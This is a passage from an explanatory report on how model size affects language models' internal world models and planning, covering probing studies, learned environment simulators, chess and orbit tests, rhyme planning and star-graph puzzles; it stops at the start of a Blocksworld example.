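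Spelling is a less convincing explanation for the other gains, because those scores are well above what spelling alone achieves, and larger models close a larger share of the remaining gap to a perfect score. That share rises most for headlines, from 21% to 54%. Larger models probably hold more accurate information about when events happened, and somewhat more accurate information about where places are.

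Garg found a more serious problem with evidence that models represent the people they talk to. Earlier researchers had trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Predictions based on the wording alone were 92% to 98% accurate. Other AI models had written the conversations while playing users with these characteristics, so the text contained clues to them by design. The model may well represent its users, but these scores don't establish that it does.

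Probes for whether a statement is true held up better. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish, where the wording of the comparisons gave no help. The probes reached 97% accuracy with both the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, compared with 49% for wording alone.

### When small models already have the information

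Probes can read some facts from small models so accurately that their accuracy can barely improve with model size. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes to read relations such as "above" and "to the left of" almost perfectly from a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) found something similar for temporal distance, meaning how far into the future a sentence refers. It studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including four sizes of Qwen3, which can be compared within one family. Some of the sentences contained phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". Others had no time words but described activities that usually take days or years, such as paying seasonal bills or planning an estate.

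Probes distinguished short from long horizons with about 99% accuracy in every model. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes weren't just memorizing examples.

Finer measurements gave mixed results on the effect of model size. Among the Qwen3 models, the two groups of sentences became more distinct as parameter count increased. For sentences with explicit time phrases, the ratio of variation between the groups to variation within them peaked at 0.21 in the smallest model and 0.30 in the largest.

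Gupta and Shenk also tested ten distances in time, from one day to 500 years, and found that all the models represent them on a roughly logarithmic scale, so one year and ten years are about as far apart internally as ten years and a hundred. The fit was already close in the smallest Qwen3 model, with an average R² of 0.92, and rose unevenly with size, to 0.94 at both 4 and 8 billion parameters and 0.95 at 14 billion.

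The models' answers improved more than the probes' accuracy did. When asked to label the sentences without time words as short or long, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 75% of the time, although a probe could read the answer from its activity with 99% accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 89% of the time, and the two larger ones did no better. The question and the probe used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that extra parameters can help a model use information that a smaller one already holds.

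Gupta and Shenk also found that the attention heads that best encode the horizon are mostly not the ones that most affect the output. They ranked each model's heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how well a probe could read the horizon from them and by how much they affected the output. The top tens on the two lists shared at most three heads, and usually none. Editing the activity along the direction that separates short from long horizons did change the output in six of the seven models. It had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

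Representing a distant date is much easier than planning for it. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as only ingredients of a world model. To find out whether larger models are better at predicting the results of actions, researchers need to test the models' predictions of what happens next.

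## Whether larger models predict the results of actions correctly

Larger language models are better at predicting the results of actions in open-ended settings such as an online shop. In small worlds with fixed rules, a model with 1.5 billion parameters does nearly as well as one with 7 billion. The best evidence for both findings comes from a single experiment on fairly small models. Most other tests of prediction use one size of network, or compare models that differ in many ways besides size. Several of these tests show that a network can predict very accurately without learning the underlying rules.

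### Predicting what a text world will do next

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate an environment. When an agent types an action, such as "open cabinet 3", the model predicts the environment's reply, such as a description of the mug inside, and whether the action has completed the agent's task. The score is the share of predictions that match the real environment exactly, so a reply with one wrong word counts as wrong.

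Three of the five environments are structured, meaning they have limited contents and fixed rules. ALFWorld simulates a household, SciWorld simulates a laboratory with simplified physics, and TextWorld generates text adventure games. The other two are open-ended. WebShop is a shopping site, and StableToolBench imitates online services that software can call for information. For every environment except StableToolBench, the researchers recorded GPT-4o's successful and failed attempts at tasks as training data.

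| Environment | Best general-purpose model, shown three examples | Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, after training | Training examples needed before accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | about 20,000 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | about 20,000 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | about 20,000 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | about 70,000 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | still rising at 160,000 |

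The general-purpose models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably have far more than 7 billion parameters. Training on an environment's own records evidently mattered more than size.

The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to measure the effect of size. In the structured environments, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had already learned most of what actions do, and larger versions were only slightly more accurate. In the open-ended environments, accuracy kept rising with size.

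A household has few rules to learn. Opening a cabinet reveals its contents, and a mug that the agent picks up is no longer on the shelf. The models for ALFWorld and SciWorld also received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets, which the agent couldn't see, so they mainly had to apply simple rules to known facts. Once accuracy is close to 100%, extra parameters can't raise it much. Accuracy on TextWorld levelled off lower, at least partly because TextWorld can describe the same room in many ways and only one wording counts as correct.

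A shopping site has far more detail to predict, and the models received no list of its products. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model responded to a search for men's loungewear with the same product code and $43.59 price as the real site. Neither had appeared earlier in the session, so the model must have remembered them from training. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks learn rarer patterns, so some of the gain from size may come from remembering more of the catalogue rather than from better understanding what a click or a search does.

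Memory can't fully explain the model's correct predictions, at least in the household environment. The researchers tested their 7-billion-parameter model on room types and layouts missing from its training data. On average, agents completed 54% of tasks inside the model's simulation and 57% in the real environment. The model received a description of each new room, but it had to work out the effects of actions there.

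Video models also show diminishing returns. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a model that takes a picture of a robot and an instruction, such as to pick up a green block, and generates a video of the robot carrying it out. They compared versions with 2, 7 and 14 billion parameters on how closely their videos matched real footage, pixel by pixel. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 19.2% higher than the smallest, and the largest scored 5.9% higher than the 7-billion-parameter version. The score rose about 10% per doubling of size between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and about 6% between 7 and 14 billion.

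Pixel scores are weak evidence about physics, because a video in which the block passes through the table could still match nearly all of the footage. The researchers also built versions of WoW on several existing video models, so the three may differ in more than size. When they increased the training data from 30,000 clips to 2 million, performance on easy tasks began to level off while performance on hard ones kept improving, which is closer to the text results.

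### Accurate predictions without the underlying rules

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits and also gives quantities that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

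Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then used their own test, the inductive bias probe. It examines how a network generalises from a few examples of something new, instead of reading the network's internal activity as other probes do. Suppose a network has learned to predict a coffee shop's sales and deliveries. A tester invents a storage fee that depends only on how many sacks are in stock, and trains the network on the fee for a hundred histories of the shop. Two very different histories can both leave forty sacks. If the network's knowledge is organised around stock, it should predict the same fee for both, and usually different fees for histories that leave different amounts. The tester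 repeats this with many invented quantities, since the network could get any one of them right by luck.

A solar system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of its sun and planets. The researchers ran the test with 100 invented quantities that depended only on this state. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

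They also tested it on gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network on examples of the size of this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple statistical method that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

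The network apparently predicted how orbits would continue using a collection of local rules that worked well for that purpose and for little else. The researchers' experiment with Othello suggested what information such rules might preserve. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the whole board. It often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all its original training required.

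A network trained on Othello games scored poorly on the inductive bias probe, but some of its knowledge of the board clearly carried over to a new question. It learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network of the same design that started from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although all three had been trained on plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems. The researchers didn't vary the size of the network in any of these experiments, so a larger one might still learn the law.

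Chess allows a stricter test, because every move is either legal or illegal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to predict each move in a game from the moves before it. The networks differed in their training games and methods, but all had 86 million parameters. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

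The researchers then made each network play Black against an adversary. The adversary picks the legal move after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced illegal moves from all 24 networks, and it succeeded in 97% of games against one network trained on 10 million games of random legal moves.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable, making an illegal move in about 39% of games, but those games started from openings in its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86%. The network had seemed to know the rules partly because its games stayed close to ones that people play. Many of the 24 networks also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the pieces move the same way however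 long a game lasts.

More training data helped consistently. Networks trained on 500,000 random games with standard next-token prediction made an illegal move in 95% of games against an opponent playing at random, and this fell to 67% with 10 million training games. Balogh and Jelasity didn't test whether more parameters would also help.

They also found evidence that the networks don't always use what they represent. A second adversary chose moves that made a probe misread the board from the network's internal activity. Sometimes the network replied with an illegal move. For the networks trained on the most data, more than 80% of those moves were illegal even on the board that the probe had read. In those cases, the network's activity contained enough information to rule out the move it played. By contrast, in the Othello experiments of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, editing the internal board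 did change the predicted moves.

General-purpose language models can be inconsistent too. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on mazes. With written reasoning, Gemini solved 80% to 86% of small mazes (5×5 to 7×7 squares) when the prompt listed which squares connect to which, but only 16% to 34% when the prompt showed the maze as a visual grid.

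A model that built the same internal map from the grid and the list of connections should do about equally well on both. Gemini may have failed at reading the grid rather than at predicting where each step leads, since the list already states which cells connect. But the models also didn't reuse what they had already worked out when they answered related questions about distances in a maze. The study tested small, inexpensive models from 2025, and it compares models from different developers rather than different sizes within a family.

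### Staying accurate over many steps

An agent that plans inside a world model relies on a chain of predictions, each based on the previous one. Li, Wang and colleagues tested such chains by letting agents attempt whole tasks inside the trained model's simulation, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

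For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld. The TextWorld ratio was high even though nearly 30% of the model's one-step predictions there didn't match exactly, so most of those mismatches can't have mattered to the plan. In WebShop the ratio was only 0.67, mainly because the model generated search results that the real site didn't return. Starting with real search results raised the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, from 0.56 to nearly 1.

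The simulation also worked less well for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld was 0.70, probably because it tried actions that rarely appeared in the recordings of GPT-4o. In a separate experiment with less training data, the researchers replaced recordings of GPT-4o alone with the same number from four different agents, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. A world model trained only on sensible behaviour may not reliably predict the results of mistakes, which are often what an agent most needs to foresee.

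Even an imperfect simulation can prevent some irreversible errors. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent can't undo a wrong purchase. The researchers let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. Allowing more checks didn't reliably help. With a limit of 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 26%.

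These agents could rely on a model trained for the environment. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) studied agents that have to keep track of a changing world on their own, using three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, navigating through locked doors, and running software tools that depend on one another's results.

The tasks vary in two main ways, state size and state dependency. State size is the number of things the agent has to track, such as rooms, containers and objects. State dependency is the number of conditions an action depends on. For example, opening a door might require only a key, or a key and two switches in the right positions. After every action, the agent writes an updated description of the world, which the researchers compare with the true state.

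In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at a state size of 5 and never at 20 or above. A finer scan with the lowest dependency put the boundary at about 14. In the other two tasks, dependency mattered more, but success still fell from high to zero over a fairly narrow range. Song and Cai compare this to heating water, which looks the same until it boils.

The sharp drop in success doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's underlying ability drops sharply. On a long task, a modest decline in accuracy per step can cause a large drop in success. If a task takes 40 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 67% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in only 13%. Another reason for caution is that Song and Cai chose the object-moving task for their main experiment partly because it had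 shown a large drop in a pilot.

In their step-by-step records, the agent's description of the world near the boundary usually became badly inaccurate before the agent attempted its first impossible action. This happened in 71% to 78% of the failed runs they analysed, depending on the task and model, with a median lead of two steps. In nearly all the other runs, both failures came at the same step. The agents often chose actions that would have made sense if their descriptions had been accurate.

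The paper's measurements don't clearly support the claim in its abstract that stronger models reach the boundary later. The boundary was at a state size of 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini therefore reached it later than both GPT-4o, which is larger, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more recent. The four models differ in far more than size, so the results can't show how much extra parameters would move the boundary. None of the four was close to the frontier by 2026.

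Newer models also have trouble with long chains of cause and effect. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) asked models to write programs that build working machines in 3D. One task involves chain reactions of 4 to 13 stages, in which a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over dominoes and tip a seesaw. The model receives a picture of the machine and has to make each stage trigger the next. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores the resulting motion from 0 to 10.

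The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in two ways. In the first, the model wrote the program in a single attempt, and GPT-6 Astra then fixed any technical errors that stopped the program from running. In the second, the model worked inside its developer's coding tool, which was Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Motion of a single mechanism | Chain reaction of 4 to 13 stages |
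|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | 6.32 | 5.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in Claude Code | 5.68 | 4.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 5.08 | 2.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single attempt | 3.24 | 1.84 |

Five other models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.15 or less on the chain reactions, even though most of their repaired programs ran. The two columns use slightly different scoring rules, so the results within the second task are better evidence of how chain length affects scores. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra in a single attempt and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they had scored on short chains. Fable 5.1's score in a single attempt dropped sharply at around five stages. GPT-6 Astra's score declined the least when it ran in Codex.

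That system had an advantage because the researchers had also used GPT-6 Astra in Codex to assemble the reference animations for the chain reactions. A model can score low for reasons other than poor prediction, such as placing a ramp slightly too far from the dominoes. The benchmark also compares models from different developers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The same model's score can change a lot depending on how it is run. GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high on chain reactions in Codex as it did in a single attempt. Peng and colleagues didn't test why, but a coding tool lets a model run its program, look for errors and revise it, so the model has less need to predict beforehand whether, for example, a ball will miss the dominoes.

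## Planning without written reasoning

Experiments with grammar and rhyme show that larger language models are better at preparing for a word before they produce it. Scaling has increased the number of steps that models can plan internally much less, when they aren't taught how. On a path-finding puzzle, a tiny network learned to plan three steps ahead, and models thousands of times larger learned to plan only four or five.

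### When an internal representation counts as a plan

Even if a probe can predict a future word from a model's activity, the model may not have planned that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the task requires no planning.

One definition of latent planning sets two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause the model to produce the word (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to choose words that lead up to the later one (backward planning).

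In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from producing "Austin", the model meets the condition for forward planning. It probably doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for sentences in which an early word depends on a later one. One of their prompts ends with "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job, so it needs some representation of "accountant" to choose correctly.

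They tested five models from the same family, Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but "a" is much more common in English than "an", so a model can get these sentences right by defaulting to "a". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on sentences that needed "an" rose steadily through the middle sizes and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

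The smaller models failed even though they had the answer. In a similar task, models read that there were five dogs and four of them left, then had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To see how the models chose, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of each layer's computation into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally responds to a single concept, and only a few are active at once. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at the word "is". They activated features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

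The researchers then set these planning features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, and the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in sentences that it had got wrong, it became much more likely to write "an". Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default and need a plan only to write "an".

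A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all others fixed. Amplification then had a much weaker effect and hurt performance as often as it helped, so the intermediate features matter. Another possibility is that the models treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in the dog sentences, where "is 1" is a much less natural unit. That makes this explanation less likely. Even if the models are planning here, though, they are planning only a word or two ahead.

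Amplifying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have much the same mechanism as the largest model. When these two models got an "an" sentence wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got one right. The largest model had many active in both cases, and the smallest rarely had any. In this task, larger models seem to do better largely because the mechanism switches on more reliably.

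### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes and still make sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line. They could change the last word by suppressing these features and adding one for "green", but only if they did so at the line break.

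The plan also affected the middle of the line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions in this example. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They studied a single model, so their work doesn't show how rhyme planning changes with size.

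Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 opening lines and found less planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyme from the first line.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The two largest models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, fairly close to their normal success rate.

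The evidence for backward planning was weak. The edit changed the middle of the second line as well as its ending. But when the researchers deleted the last word and let the edited model choose again, it was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the old middle as after the new one. They did find a few features that seemed to be used to plan short phrases, such as one for "night" that became active before "in the night". When they activated such features in simple stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word.

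Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged its activity at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. One of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion parameters, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

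They then hid the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to supply the missing word. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained clues to it. Larger models generally scored higher, as did models further trained to follow instructions.

The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the edited features in place, so a model could still produce the new rhyme even when the middle of the line suited it badly. That could hide a small amount of backward planning. Maar and colleagues left only the middle of the line to guide the model, and counted any result above chance as evidence of planning. Both sets of results are consistent with a planning ability that is weak in small models and grows with size.

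In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes can misidentify where a model stores its plan. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from the model's activity at the line break, and compared their accuracy with that of probes at the next token. In Gemma 3, the line-break probes were more accurate by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, they were clearly more accurate only in the largest models.

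The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the largest Gemma 3 model, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, even though the rhyme could be decoded there with a probe. Those models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote.

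A probe that became more accurate with size could therefore be detecting information that the model doesn't use. Size also doesn't determine where the plan is, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. Maar and colleagues could steer through the line break in the Gemma 2 model with only 9 billion parameters. Ma and Rui's main swapping experiment used five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a wide 95% interval, from 48% to 78%. The difference between the models was much larger than that uncertainty.

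### How far ahead internal activity reaches

Rhyme is a special case because a couplet's form roughly fixes where the planned word will go. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from how common each token is.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how this reach varies with the task. They trained small language models and compressed all the internal activity over a prompt into a short code, A. They did the same for the activity that determines each later token, giving a code B. They then calculated the mutual information between the two,

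I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which is zero if knowing one code gives no help in guessing the other, and higher the more it helps.

In text generated from an artificial grammar, mutual information fell quickly. Ten tokens ahead, it was about a fifth of its value for the next token. A larger model, with 300 million parameters, showed the same decline.

It lasted longer in a task that required finding a route between two points. On routes with two unknown stops, the network's activity over the prompt contained more information about the second stop than the first, as one would expect if the network worked backwards from the destination. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, and the activity also contained information about the correct route that the model didn't choose. On short routes, it contained 7.6 times as much information about that route as about the decoy.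 On longer routes, where this model succeeded only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

These are correlations, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't edit the models' activity to test whether the models used the information. Still, the results suggest that small models prepare further ahead when a task requires it. The results don't show how many steps a model can work through before it answers when each step depends on the last.

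### A puzzle with no shortcuts

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured this with star graphs. A star graph has a central point, the source, and several branches of equal length. Here is one with three branches, each three steps long:

```
5 – 12 – 3 – 8
5 – 7 – 14 – 2
5 – 9 – 1 – 11
```

Instead of this picture, the model receives the connections in random order: 14 2, 5 9, 3 8, 7 14, 1 11, 12 3, 5 7, 9 1, 5 12. It also receives the source, 5, and the target, 2, and must immediately output the first point after 5 on the route to 2. The answer is 7. One way to find it is to work back from the target: 2 connects to 14, 14 to 7, and 7 to the source.

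From the source, points 12, 7 and 9 look the same because each connects to one further point and all the branches have the same length. The numbers are random, so a model can't learn that 7 is usually a good choice, and the order of the list doesn't help either. The researchers left out branches of only two steps because the answer there is the number that appears next to the target. They asked for only the first point because the rest of the route is easy once a model has chosen a branch.

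Each model trained on puzzles of a single depth and learned only from the correct final answer, so it got no credit for partial progress. In this example, a model that worked back from 2 but stopped one step short would answer 14, which counts as wrong, just like 8 or 11.

The researchers tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each depth. They counted a depth as solved if a model beat guessing with at least one of these branch counts, by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. The small network in the table started from random parameters, while the others were already pretrained.

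| Model | Training puzzles for each setting | Deepest puzzles learned | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 steps | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 steps | all |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 steps | all |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 steps | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 steps | 4, 5 |
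| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Within each Qwen family, roughly quadrupling the parameter count added one step, and so did moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at nearly the same size.

Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they gave it three solved examples instead, with its written reasoning turned off. It managed seven steps and failed at eight. This result isn't directly comparable with the other ceilings, because GPT-5.4 may have met similar problems of many depths in its earlier training. Extra training might also have raised its ceiling, as it did for GPT-4o, which reached only four steps from examples alone.

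The trained models' ceilings are uncertain. The larger Qwen models had fewer training puzzles than the smaller ones, and GPT-4o had only 100, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size. GPT-4o solved five-step puzzles with three and five branches, but not with four. Since four branches shouldn't be harder than five, whether a training run succeeds seems to depend partly on luck, and more runs might have raised some of the ceilings.

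The way the small network learned suggests the same conclusion. It first learned to name any point next to the source, which is no better than guessing among the branches. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or started memorizing its training puzzles. On four-step puzzles it never made that jump, even when the researchers increased the number of layers from 8 to as many as 32 or made the layers wider.

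### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Models could solve deeper puzzles than they could learn from. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned nothing useful from training on six-step puzzles, but after training on five-step puzzles they could solve some six-step ones. Xu and colleagues put the limit of this generalization at eight steps, but they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine steps.

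Carrying out a strategy that a model has already found is therefore easier than discovering it from final answers alone. But execution also failed on puzzles that were too deep. Models often chose a point on the correct branch but stopped too early, as if they had answered 14 instead of 7 in the example. This mistake accounted for 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's errors.

When the researchers trained models to write out the route back from the target ("2 14 7" in the example), the limit disappeared. The Qwen models solved 20-step puzzles almost perfectly after only about 20 training updates. This training both taught the models the method and gave them somewhere to store each intermediate result.

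Another experiment helps separate the two. The researchers taught the small network to write out the route, then gradually removed the written steps from its training until it produced only the answer. It could then solve six-step puzzles internally, up from three steps without this training, but only when they had two branches. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps. Teaching the method was enough to extend latent planning in the simplest puzzles, but harder ones seemed to exceed what such a small network could do internally.

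Easier puzzles can also teach the method. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained a tiny six-layer network on route-finding puzzles of mixed depths, from 1 to 20 steps. The network solved new puzzles almost perfectly, including star graphs, without writing anything out. Xu and colleagues cite this result more cautiously, saying it covers at least 15 steps.

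The network seems to have found an efficient method, in which each layer joins stretches of route that earlier layers have found, so the distance covered can double with each layer. In the example, one layer could record that 7 leads to 14 and that 14 leads to 2, and the next could combine these to record that 7 leads to 2. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a suitably built network with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. That is 33 steps for eight layers, the depth of Xu and colleagues' small network. The proof requires the network to be wide enough for the puzzle, but it suggests that a shortage of layers isn't what stopped the small network at three steps.

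Mixed depths probably help because a network can learn two-step puzzles first, then extend the method to three steps and then four. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training puzzles, compared with 100,000 for the small network in the star-graph study. Their network could also use connections anywhere in the list when processing each token, while a standard language model can use only earlier tokens.

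The training data has to include enough hard puzzles. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network on randomly generated graphs, most of which needed only one or two steps, it did poorly on five-step puzzles even though it had seen some in training. A network trained on puzzles of up to 12 steps could solve those with 13 or 14 steps, but not more.

On puzzles with up to 31 points, Saparov and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to learn the method. When they kept the network's size fixed and made the puzzles larger, the chance that a training run would succeed fell almost to zero. All these networks were small, and the researchers don't rule out that much larger ones would behave differently.

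### What greater size adds

On the star graphs, larger models handled many branches better. The small network couldn't learn even three-step puzzles with ten branches, while every larger one solved them almost perfectly.

Larger models were also more reliable at depths that smaller ones could partly manage. Xu and colleagues scored this as skill, which corrects accuracy for guessing. With k branches,

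skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. After seeing three solved examples, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had an average skill of 0.22 on three-step puzzles, compared with 0.50 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On four-step puzzles, GPT-4o scored 0.44 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.99, although those two models differ in more than size. The grammar experiments showed a similar improvement in reliability, with the planning features for "an" becoming active more consistently in larger models.

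The planning depth that models discovered unaided changed far less. The largest Qwen3 model has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small network and was also pretrained, but it learned to plan only two steps further. This limit depends on the training, which makes it less reassuring for supervisors who rely on reading written reasoning. Ordinary training data contains problems of many depths, so a language model might learn a method from easy cases that it would never discover from hard ones alone.

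Most real problems also contain partial clues that star graphs lack by design. A model could use these clues to reach a good decision in fewer internal steps, or to find a method it would otherwise miss. Newer designs might also raise the limit. The most recent model Xu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4. Looped networks, which reportedly include GPT-6 Astra, may be better suited to star graphs because tracing a route back means repeating the same operation at every step.

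## Planning in written reasoning

Language models can plan much further ahead when they write out their reasoning than when they have to answer at once. In the main star-graph experiments, models learned to plan at most five steps ahead without writing out their reasoning. Since 2025, reasoning models have written correct plans hundreds of steps long for puzzles with fixed rules. Most of that progress came with models trained to reason at length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. In a comparison of three sizes of one model, the larger ones planned better, but training made a bigger difference.

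### A problem with three blocks

Classical planning deals with problems whose rules are fully known and whose actions always have the same effects. Its standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table.

```
Start        Goal
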